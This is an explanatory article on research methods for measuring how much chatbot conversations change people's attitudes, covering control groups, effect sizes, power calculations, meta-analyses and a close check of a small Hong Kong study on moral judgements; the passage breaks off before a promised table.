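# Measuring how persuasive chatbots are: small laboratory studies, student participants and what they show about the public

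## What a persuasion experiment measures

Research on AI persuasion examines how much conversations with chatbots change what people think and do. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to write fluent replies. In a persuasion experiment, researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for a position, have people talk with it, and measure how much their views change. Most of this research dates from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of this research by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), covers experiments on politics, public health, marketing, charitable giving and the correction of false beliefs.

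Some persuasion experiments involve a couple of dozen students at one university, and others involve tens of thousands of adults who are paid to take online surveys. Both produce a number, and how far it can be read as a fact about chatbots and people in general depends on how the researchers arrived at it.

### One session from start to finish

Suppose a participant reads the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre" and rates her agreement as 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). Software then assigns her at random to one of two chatbots. The persuasive chatbot has instructions to argue for the charge, while the control chatbot is the same model with instructions to chat about holiday plans. She exchanges messages with her chatbot for about ten minutes and then rates the statement again. If she now chooses 55, her attitude change is 15 points.

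Real studies follow this pattern closely. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), online participants rated one of ten statements about UK policy, had a conversation, and rated the statement again. The median persuasive conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. Control participants chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political subject. Each rating was the average of three 0–100 questions, which reduces the effect of a careless answer to any one of them.

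Random assignment matters most. If participants could pick their chatbot, those who chose the political conversation would probably care more about politics, and any later difference between the groups might come from that. Assigning them at random makes the groups alike on average in every respect, including traits that nobody measured.

### Computing the treatment effect

Here are invented results for 100 people who went through the road-charge session.

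| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot (50 people) | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Control chatbot (50 people) | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| Persuasive minus control | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The treatment effect is the average outcome with the persuasive chatbot minus the average outcome in the control condition, here 62 − 54 = 8 points. The persuasive group moved by 12 points, but the control group moved by 4 even though nobody had argued with them about road charges. Perhaps giving the first rating made them think about traffic, or they guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In studies that recruit only people with extreme views, an extreme first answer is also often partly a fluke, so the second tends to fall nearer the middle. Whatever moved the control group presumably moved the persuasive group too, and subtracting the control average keeps that shared movement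 out of the estimate.

The control group's task can matter a good deal. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six chatbots, and a quarter of them talked only about travel. Six of the twelve policy topics concerned chatbots, so using one for ten minutes might have changed people's opinions even without any discussion of policy. A control group that sat and waited would not have accounted for any such effect.

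Researchers who assign participants to groups at random don't need the first rating. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment on propaganda in which 24.4% of people who had read nothing agreed with a thesis, compared with 43.5% of those who had read an article by GPT-3, an early language model. The 19-point gap is a treatment effect, even though the researchers did not record anyone's view beforehand. If a study has before-and-after ratings but no control group, researchers have no comparable way to make up for the missing group.

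A subtler mistake is to include a control group but not compare the treated group with it. Some researchers test whether each group changed significantly from its own starting point, find that only the treated group did, and conclude that the treatment worked. In *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, Bland and Altman (2011) describe this error in medical trials, including one of an "anti-ageing" skin cream. The cream group improved significantly and the placebo group did not, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Bland and Altman also simulated 10,000 trials with 30 people in each group and two identical treatments. In 37% of them, one group showed a significant change and the other did not. Comparing the groups directly gave a false positive in under 5%, as the test is designed to do.

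### Three statistical terms

An 8-point difference is hard to interpret without knowing how widely opinions vary. The standardised effect divides the difference by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out the ratings are. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect in the table is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32. That spread is realistic, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which also used a 0–100 scale, reported standard deviations of about 26 before the chat and 27 after it. Standardising lets readers compare a study that used a 7-point scale with one that used a 100-point scale. But in a like-minded group with a standard deviation of only 16 points, the same 8-point difference gives a standardised effect of 0.5, so the chatbot looks more persuasive only because opinions in the group vary less.

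The standard error is how far an estimate would typically be from the true value if researchers repeated the study with new participants. For two groups of 50 and a standard deviation of 25 points, it is 25 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 5 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −2 to 18. Over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals contain the true effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn that this does not mean the true effect has a 95% chance of lying in this particular interval. The invented result is compatible with no effect and with an effect of 18 points, so "no significant effect" would be a poor summary of it. If people's ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, an analysis that compares participants who gave the same first rating cuts the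 standard error from 5 to 3, and the interval shrinks to roughly 2 to 14.

Good reports give the average change, its interval and the standardised effect together, but readers still have to check what these figures describe. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, reports that belief fell by an average of 11.6 points when the chatbot supplied facts without any instruction to persuade, with an interval from 7.9 to 15.3 and a standardised effect of 0.57. These figures describe the attitude change within one group. In another group, where the chatbot had to do without facts, belief fell by 3.8 points, so the facts themselves account for nearer 8 points.

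### People, chatbots, issues and situations

The confidence interval accounts for chance in who took part and which chatbot they were assigned, but not for how the result might differ with chatbots, issues or settings the study didn't use. Every persuasion study samples people, chatbots with their prompts, issues and situations, and its conclusion may not hold if any of these changes.

People who already agree with a statement can't move as far towards it as people who oppose it. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants who began fairly opposed to a statement and 3.7 among those who began fairly supportive. A sample that already leaned towards the chatbot's position would have shown a smaller lead.

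Chatbots also differ in how persuasive they are, even when they share a name. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart. The older version moved people by 8.6 points and the newer by 11.8. The effect also depended on the prompt. It was 10.6 points when models were told to concentrate on facts and evidence, and 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Even with a fixed model and prompt, participants do not all receive the same treatment. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that each reply depends on what the participant has just typed, so no two people have the same conversation.

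The number of issues a study covers is easy to overlook because a study of one issue can still have thousands of participants. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policy issues, so a researcher who had picked only one of them could have found a lead anywhere in that range. The 2025 study used 707 issues, 19 models and eight prompting strategies, partly so that its results would not depend on one such choice. A typical small study tests one model with one prompt on perhaps one or two issues, so it samples only one chatbot however many students it recruits.

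The situation covers where the conversation happens and why. Three settings are usual:

- In a campus laboratory, participants recruited through a university talk with the chatbot under the researchers' eyes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), for instance, had 24 participants, each of whom held short conversations of six to eight minutes. Such a setting allows close observation and physical sensors.
- An online panel supplies people who have registered with a company such as Prolific to take studies for pay. They take part on their own devices, and researchers can recruit thousands of them.
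- A field experiment randomises what happens in people's ordinary use of a product or in ordinary life.

The setting can greatly change how much a chatbot persuades people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The openly persuasive chatbot was more direct and participants could not avoid the topic, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Still, the gap is large enough that we can't readily assume an effect measured in an assigned conversation would hold in daily life.

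### Whether the estimate is fair

A student study can be biased, too small or unrepresentative. These are separate problems, and a study can avoid any one of them and still have the other two. People who distrust student studies often treat them as a single complaint.

Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of a chatbot's effect on the people tested, whether they are 40 students or 40,000 adults, unless something later introduces bias. The usual cause is dropout. If sceptics lose patience with the persuasive chatbot and leave, the ones who stay will look more persuaded than the full group would have been. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5% of participants left before the final measurement, and in two of the four experiments the rate differed between conditions. The team therefore recalculated AI's lead under pessimistic assumptions about the missing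 people, and AI remained ahead.

A small study can validly report an interval from −2 to 18, but it is too wide to show much about how large the effect is or whether there is one. Small samples also reduce power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists.

The target population is the group of people a conclusion is meant to be about. Suppose the road-charge chatbot moves students by 8 points, a fifth of the public responds as students do, and everyone else moves by 3. The average effect on the public is then 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4 points. A study with a million students would estimate the 8-point effect very precisely, but that is twice the effect on the public. Adding students narrows the interval around 8 without bringing the estimate closer to 4. If all groups moved by 8 points, the student estimate would also be right for the public, but we can't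 tell which case holds from the students' results alone.

### What a result can support

How much these limitations matter depends on the claim. The most modest claim is that some chatbot, on some issue, persuaded some people. One sound experiment with a clearly positive effect is enough to establish that, even if all the participants were students, because the claim hardly depends on whether they represent the public.

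It is harder to say how much chatbots change attitudes than whether they do, because any estimate applies to a particular population, model, issue and time. In the first two studies of the 2026 experiments, AI persuaders moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control chat. That average is for capable models discussing British policy questions, with attitudes measured minutes after the conversation. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the conversations they followed up had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

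To claim that a chatbot beats people or rival models, researchers must sample the rivals as well as the participants. A study that compares a chatbot with one graduate student shows only how it compares with that student. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 132 ordinary people and 56 elite debaters, among others, and found that AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models using 19,145 participants and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Good persuaders differ less from one another than from no persuader at all, so detecting the differences between them takes more data. AI's lead over humans was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants that Hackenburg's team examined, though its size varied, so a ranking may hold in a population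 where the exact figures do not.

Claims about society require the most evidence. People have to encounter the chatbot and keep talking to it before it can persuade them, so the estimates in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) account for whether voters receive a message as well as whether they accept it. A changed rating must also lead to changed behaviour, and it may not. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but the effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong results from studies have not turned into persuasion in the real world at all. That is probably too confident, since a covert campaign that worked would be hard to spot. Still,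 no laboratory study, with students or anyone else, can show who would choose to have these conversations and how often.

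## How many participants, issues and conversations are needed

Fifty people per group were too few to show whether the road-charge chatbot had any effect. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can estimate how many people they need.

### The sample-size formula

For two groups of equal size, the usual calculation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − r²) ÷ effect²

Here n is the number of people in each group, SD is the standard deviation of the ratings, and r is the correlation between people's ratings before and after the conversation. The effect is the true treatment effect researchers want 80% power to detect.

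The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve that the estimates would form if researchers ran the same study many times. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the studies would miss that threshold and power would be 50%. If the true effect were 0.84 standard errors larger, only a fifth would miss it and power would be 80%. For 80% power, the study therefore has to be large enough for the true effect to equal 2.8 standard errors.

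The standard error of the difference between two group averages is SD × √(2/n), where the 2 appears because both averages are uncertain. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula without its r term. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

The term 1 − r² is the share of the variation in final ratings that the first ratings can't predict. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points and the true effect is 5. Researchers who collect only final ratings need 393 people per group. If they also have first ratings that correlate at 0.8 with the final ones, 1 − r² is 0.36 and they need 142 people per group. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number only to 295.

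Analysts get the full reduction in sample size only if they compare people who gave the same first rating, usually with a regression. If they instead subtract the first rating from the second, they need 157 people per group when the two ratings correlate at 0.8, and they get no reduction when the correlation is 0.5.

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible but slightly optimistic. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, people who started one point higher finished 0.79 points higher on average. If the ratings are about equally spread before and after, that implies a correlation between 0.7 and 0.8. At 0.7, the study would need about 200 people per group. All these sample sizes count only people who finish, so researchers have to recruit a few more.

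### Thirty people per group

Many campus studies have only about 30 people in each group. If a study that small collects only final ratings, and the effect and standard deviation are still 5 and 25 points, the standard error is 25 × √(2/30), or about 6.5 points, which is larger than the effect. Power is about 12%, so roughly seven in eight such studies would find no significant effect of a chatbot that really does persuade people.

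The eighth study is misleading in another way, because it exaggerates the effect. Its estimate can be significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 6.5, or about 12.7 points, in either direction, so an estimate close to the true 5 points can't be significant. Significant estimates average about 15.8 points in size, which is 3.2 times the true effect (the exaggeration ratio). About one in 40 of them points in the wrong direction, as if the chatbot had moved people away from the position it argued for.

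Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. To estimate them, the analyst takes the study's standard error and a plausible true effect from outside the study, then calculates what results the same design would give if repeated many times. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10%. The table applies this method to the 5-point effect.

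| People per group | Earlier ratings (r = 0.8) | Standard error | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | not used | 6.5 | 12% | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| 30 | used | 3.9 | 25% | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | used | 2.1 | 65% | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 142 | used | 1.8 | 80% | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 393 | not used | 1.8 | 80% | 3.5 | 1.1 |

Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48%. The 8-point gap was statistically significant, but earlier research on births suggests that any real difference is well under one point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from this survey would on average be eight times too large, and it would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

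Choosing the plausible effect is the hard part. Gelman and Carlin advise against taking it from a pilot or a single earlier study, since a small study that attracts attention has usually overestimated its effect. They also advise against using the smallest effect that would matter in practice, because the true effect may be smaller still. Persuasion researchers have a fairly good starting estimate, because large experiments typically find effects of 8 to 14 points for capable chatbots.

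Selecting only significant results exaggerates the effect. If 100 teams each ran the 30-person-per-group study, their estimates would average close to 5 points, but if only the significant ones were published, those would average about 15. A team can avoid most of this problem, even with few participants, by committing to report its estimate and interval whatever they turn out to be.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a later critique in a psychology methods journal, argues that these error rates are of limited help in designing or interpreting studies. It recommends measures such as the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been statistically significant, which is 12.7 points in the example. This is probably more useful to readers of a published study, because they can check it without guessing the true effect. If a small study's significant result is only just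 above its critical effect size, it could easily be an overestimate. Gelman (2016) also had reservations about the error rates, writing in *More on my paper with John Carlin* that he would not usually use them himself because he would rather not summarise results by statistical significance at all.

### Differences between chatbots and between groups of people

Detecting a 1-point difference between two persuasive chatbots takes about 9,800 people per group, or 3,500 if the analysis accounts for participants' ratings from before the conversation. A study with 30 students per chatbot therefore can't rank chatbots that are similarly persuasive.

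Tests of whether an effect differs between kinds of people are just as demanding. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot persuades newcomers to AI more than frequent users, with equal numbers of each. Gelman (2023) sets out the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. With N people, half of them in the control condition, the overall effect has a standard error of 2 × SD ÷ √N. To compare newcomers with frequent users, the analyst estimates the effect separately for each and subtracts one from the other. Each estimate uses only half the sample, and both contribute error, so the standard error of the difference is twice as large, at 4 × SD ÷ √N.

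Detecting a difference between the two effects that is as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect, because the standard error of the difference is twice as large. Detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many. The next table keeps the average effect at 5 points and uses earlier ratings. Detecting that average effect takes 284 people in total.

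| Effect on newcomers | Effect on frequent users | Difference | Total people needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 284 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1,136 |
| 6.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 4,544 |

Gelman treats the last case as the sensible default because most treatments that work at all have broadly similar effects on most people. In that case, a study with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect the difference. If the study finds a significant difference, its estimate is on average more than three times the true difference.

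The table also assumes that half the participants are newcomers. If only one in ten is, which could easily happen on a campus where nearly everyone uses ChatGPT, the totals needed to detect a difference rise by a further factor of 2.8. With 60 participants and no earlier ratings, even a 5-point difference between two equal subgroups would be significant only about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no difference.

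The same difficulty affects follow-up studies that test whether an effect shrinks under a new condition. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives the example of a two-group experiment with 100 people. If the new condition shrinks the effect by 70%, the follow-up needs 800 people to match the power of the first study. The blog suggests that many published interactions "worked" because researchers tried several ways of splitting their participants, or because they made the mistake that Bland and Altman described, treating one significant and one non-significant result as proof of a difference.

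Differences between models in how a prompt affects them are easier to detect when the effects are in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues found that telling models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT substantially less so. If a prompt adds 3 points for one model and subtracts 3 for another, the gap between the effects is 6 points but the average effect is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the prompt made no difference.

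### Many conversations from few people

A team that has 30 participants hold ten conversations each can report 300 conversations. These aren't 300 independent observations, because a person who is hard to persuade in the first conversation will probably be hard to persuade in the ninth. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from lasting differences between people.

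When each person talks to only one of the chatbots, the effective sample size is the total number of conversations divided by 1 + (m − 1) × the intraclass correlation, where m is the number of conversations per person. If the correlation is 0.5, 300 conversations from 30 people, at 10 each, are worth 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55 conversations with different people. Increasing the number to 100 conversations each would raise the effective sample size only to 59. An analyst who treated the 300 conversations as if they came from 300 different people would report a standard error less than half as large as it should be.

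A within-person design, in which each participant talks to both chatbots, can recover some of the lost precision. The analyst compares each person's two outcomes, so lasting differences between people cancel out. If a person's two outcomes correlate at 0.5, detecting a 5-point difference takes 197 people in total, compared with 786 in a design with separate groups and no earlier ratings. The sample is smaller partly because the outcomes are correlated and partly because each person is used twice.

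Within-person designs are less suited to attitudes because people don't return to their starting view before the second conversation. If both chatbots argue about road charges, the second begins where the first left off. Randomising the order spreads this carry-over evenly between the chatbots but doesn't remove it. Researchers can also give each chatbot a different issue, but people's views on road charges may correlate only weakly with their views on nuclear power, in which case much of the design's advantage disappears. Within-person designs work best for outcomes that return to baseline quickly, such as heart rate or attention, and for ratings of the chatbots themselves.

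A within-person study needs enough participants even if it measures the chatbot's effect on each person perfectly. Suppose that effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 30 participants, the estimated average effect in the wider population has a standard error of at least 10 ÷ √30, or 1.8 points, however many conversations each person has.

### Few issues

Testing more issues also reduces error. In the 2026 experiments, the range of AI's leads over human persuaders across ten issues implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. Some of that variation is chance, but if all of it reflected real differences between issues, a researcher who tested only one issue would typically miss the average lead by about 2 points, even with unlimited participants. Testing four issues would reduce the error to about 1 point, and testing sixteen would reduce it to about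 half a point.

A researcher could recruit 7,000 people to detect a one-point difference in persuasiveness between two chatbots, but if they all discuss road charges, the study will show only which chatbot is more persuasive on that issue. Spreading the same people over many issues requires no extra participants and supports a much broader conclusion. A study with 60 participants can also cover many issues, so its estimate will not depend on one topic, though it will still be imprecise.

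### A study with 76,977 participants

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study in *Science* was much larger than a campus study. It tested 19 models on 707 issues across three experiments, with UK participants recruited through Prolific. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but many people took part in more than one, so the number of different individuals was 42,357. The team estimated effects within each experiment before averaging across them, so the overlap affects the averages more than the results of each experiment.

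The researchers started with ten issues from YouGov polls, avoiding any with very high or very low support. For later conversations, they combined several hundred topics from YouGov's website with policy positions that GPT-4o generated in 15 areas of British politics. They removed unclear or irrelevant ones by hand, which left 697 additional issues.

The table shows some of the differences they found. The last column shows how many people per group a new two-group study would need to detect each one. It uses the formula above and assumes a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later ratings.

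| Comparison | Difference in points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o (August 2024) against no persuasion | 8.6 | 48 |
| Newer against older version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 290 |
| GPT-4o in conversation against a 200-word message it wrote | 2.9 | 410 |
| Prompt to use facts against basic prompt | 2.3 | 670 |
| Model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.6 | 1,400 |
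| Personalised against generic arguments | 0.4 | 19,000 |

A careful campus study could detect the first of these effects but would probably miss the others. This may explain some disagreements in the literature. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a smaller study had not found conversation more persuasive than a static message, and that researchers disagree about whether tailoring arguments to the individual helps. They estimate the effect of tailoring at 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. In a study with 142 people per group, an estimate would have to be at least 3.5 points to be significant, about eight times as large. Small studies of tailoring would therefore produce mostly null results and a few large estimates, even if the true effect were equally small in all of them.

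Some comparisons were uncertain even at this scale. One tested a method in which a second model picks the reply it predicts will be most persuasive. For large commercial models, this changed persuasion by −0.08 points in one experiment and +0.80 in the next. Only the second result was statistically significant, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the results don't contradict each other. Their average, weighted toward the more precise result, was 0.63 points.

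To estimate how persuasive an AI could be under the most favourable conditions, the team used one part of the data to predict which conversations would be most persuasive and another to measure the effect. Picking the conditions with the best results and quoting those same results would have exaggerated the effect, because those results would have been partly due to luck. The 500 conversations they selected moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions.

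The participants were a convenience sample, so their large number did not make them representative of the UK population. But weighting them to match that population by age, sex and education barely changed the main results.

### Combining studies

A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies, which can make up for the small size of each. But publication bias can still distort the pooled result, because significant results are published more often than others. If the true effect were 5 points and studies with 30 people per group were published only when their results were significant, pooling twenty of the published studies would give a narrow confidence interval around 15 points.

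Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders. They screened 112 papers and kept seven, with 12 effect estimates and 17,422 participants. They excluded another four because the papers lacked the necessary statistics and their authors did not supply enough when asked. The pooled difference was g = 0.02 (interval −0.05 to 0.09), where g is a standardised effect with a small correction for sample size. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, this is half a point in AI's favour, with an interval from about −1 to +2.

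This result compares AI with people, so it doesn't mean that chatbots fail to persuade. The average also isn't a good guide to any particular case, because an estimated 76% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The 12 estimates covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both single messages and conversations, and topics from vaccination to propaganda. The search ended in May 2025, before the experiments in which AI beat elite debaters.

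Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation between studies by model, format and topic. None of these made a significant difference on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation. That figure is less impressive because the combined analysis fits six coefficients to only 12 estimates. The analysis also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, the opposite of what the simple comparison suggested. The team warns that it may be fitting noise.

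Two checks for publication bias gave different results. Egger's test, which tests for a systematic link between a study's precision and its result, was significant (p = 0.018). In the trim-and-fill method, analysts plot the results and add imaginary studies where a gap suggests that unpublished ones are missing. Here they added none. Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of publication bias was low. It seems safer to call it unresolved, because 12 estimates are too few for either check to be reliable, and small studies can also differ from large ones for reasons other than publication bias, such as using a different format.

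All seven studies in the meta-analysis recruited participants through Prolific, Lucid or MTurk, and the smallest comparison had 300 participants. The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether results differ in student samples or in studies with a few dozen participants.

Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, later built a system of AI agents that searches for studies, extracts their statistics and pools them. Two of them had also worked on the earlier meta-analysis, which the team used as a benchmark. The system pooled 20 estimates from eight studies, and the result was less neutral than the earlier one, with g = 0.14 in favour of language models (interval 0.06 to 0.23). Variation between studies was even higher, at 88%, and Egger's test was again significant (p = 0.006).

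Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two results as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.2. That standard is generous, since one result is practically zero and the other is clearly positive. The two analyses shared five studies. The automated analysis missed two studies that the other included and added three, one of which measured which messages people preferred and, according to the team, did not belong. Its research question also allowed comparison messages that no human had written. The studies vary so much that adding or dropping a few can shift the average noticeably, so the change from 0.02 to 0.14 is weak evidence that AI has become more persuasive than humans.

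Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* is much broader, covering 121 experiments and 53,977 participants. They found AI about as persuasive as humans overall, but they counted virtual assistants and robot journalists as AI, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

### When a small study is enough

Small studies are easiest to justify when the effect is large. With 30 people per group and a correlation of 0.8 between ratings before and after the conversation, a study has 80% power to detect an effect of about 11 points. Several effects measured in large experiments are close to that size. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. A campus study that recruits people who disagree, and compares a capable chatbot with a neutral conversation, may well have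 enough participants to show that persuasion occurred. The calculation is only a rough guide, because recruiting only people who disagree changes both the spread of the ratings and their correlation.

Detecting a large effect takes even fewer participants when each person talks to both chatbots. Suppose 24 people each talk to a persuasive and a neutral chatbot in random order, and 20 of them have a higher heart rate with the persuasive one. If the chatbots made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 650 studies. The result would be good evidence of a real response in these participants, but it would not give a precise average for the public.

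In a laboratory, researchers can fit participants with sensors, track where they look and interview them straight afterwards, which is hard to do with thousands of people at home. In a study with 24 participants, such as *Sensed but Not Told*, a sensor may record thousands of readings per person, but the sample size for conclusions about people in general is still 24.

A small pilot can show whether participants understand the questions, whether the chatbot keeps to its instructions and how many people give up halfway. With 20 people per group, the standard error is about 8 points, far too large to estimate a 5-point effect, but the pilot does give a rough figure for the standard deviation, to within about 20% either way. That range still leaves the required sample size uncertain by a factor of more than two, so a cautious team plans for the upper end.

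Results from small studies can also be combined. Thirteen studies with 30 people per group have about as many people as one study with 393 per group, so together they would estimate the 5-point effect about as precisely if they all measure the same thing and report their results. They could also cover thirteen issues and several campuses, which a single large study often does not.

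## What to compare and what to record, shown on two small university studies

What a small study can show also depends on what the researchers compared and recorded. Two university studies from 2026 are useful examples because both teams described their methods in enough detail for readers to check them.

### Moral judgements in Hong Kong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change how wrong people think an act is. They recruited 54 people through online advertisements and bulk emails at the University of Hong Kong, and dropped one whose data were incomplete. The other 53 had a mean age of 22.8 and had used generative AI for about 26 months on average. Psychology students could not take part because they might have had expectations about the design.

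Each participant went through eight rounds in a private room. Each round began with a description of misconduct, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. The participant rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and gave both ratings again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the misconduct and tried to change the immorality rating. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated the same eight scenarios again through an emailed link.

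The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one of the two at random if it was exactly 5.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Unrelated chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

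These averages come from only 26 people. The other 21 who returned had rated all four of their persuasive-round scenarios at 5 or higher, so they had no strictness rounds to analyse. Among all 47, ratings in the leniency rounds fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and then to 6.81.

### Checking the effect sizes

Right after the conversation, ratings had risen by 1.25 points in the strictness rounds and fallen by 0.39 in the leniency rounds. Teng and colleagues report these shifts as standardised effects of 1.576 and 0.735. By convention, an effect of 0.8 is large, so the leniency shift counts as nearly large even though it was less than half a point on a 9-point scale.

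Much of this is due to the divisor. Dividing the shifts by the average spread of the ratings before and after gives 0.95 and 0.45. Even that spread is artificially narrow, because each row contains only ratings that began on one side of the midpoint, and many are averages over several scenarios. When the team piloted the scenarios on 42 other people, single ratings had standard deviations of 2.0 to 2.8. Dividing by those gives about 0.5 and 0.16. All these figures describe the same shifts, so it is safer to rely on the shifts in scale points.

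The team also combined both directions into a persuasion index, the change in the chatbot's intended direction divided by the first rating. It averaged 0.087 in the persuasive rounds and −0.020 in the unrelated chats. For this comparison the team reports t(50) = 3.514 and a standardised effect (Cohen's d) of 0.181, which are inconsistent. The t value is the average difference divided by its standard error. When each person supplies both scores, the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, so d should equal t ÷ √n. There were 51 people after the team removed two outliers (the 50 in brackets is n − 1), so d should be 3.514 ÷ √51 = 0.49, nearly three times the printed value.

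Two other effects in the paper fail the same check. The paper prints a d of 0.413 for the index at two weeks, which should be 0.31, and 0.305 for the punishment index, which should be 0.33. In both cases the printed number equals the standard deviation of the differences, so someone probably copied the wrong column from the statistics software. That doesn't explain the 0.181, since the standard deviation there is about 0.22. The paper also gives the largest two-week effect as 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the text. None of these errors changes the averages, and the worst of them made the main result look weaker than it was.

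Teng and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance, which many small studies don't do. They concluded that 90% power required 21 people for the analysis by direction and 35 for the index. For the first figure, they assumed a very large effect (Cohen's f of 0.50, where 0.40 already counts as large). For the second, they assumed a d of 0.50, which they call large, though it is conventionally medium. An ordinary two-sided test would need about 44 people to detect that effect, and the study had more. The strictness analysis had 26 people, which counts as enough only because the team assumed such a large effect. Judging from its p-value, the 1.25-point rise has a confidence interval of very roughly 0.6 to 1.9.

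### Regression to the mean

People give extreme ratings partly by chance. Someone who rates the manager's favouritism at 2 may think it fairly harmless, but she may also have misread the description or answered in a hurry. She probably won't make the same mistake when she rates it again, so her second answer will tend to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are. The article warns that analysts can easily mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a programme without an equivalent comparison group.

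In the Hong Kong study, the chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, the same directions regression to the mean would have moved them anyway, so even a chatbot that argued for nothing would have appeared to persuade in both directions.

The size of the movement depends on the retest correlation, meaning how closely people's second answers match their first when nothing has happened in between. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes*, written for cell therapy trials, derives the relation from ordinary linear regression. If the ratings are equally spread on both occasions, it comes to

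expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

where r is the retest correlation. The table applies this to the Hong Kong starting points. It assumes an overall average of 6, close to the 6.06 that the team reports for first ratings.

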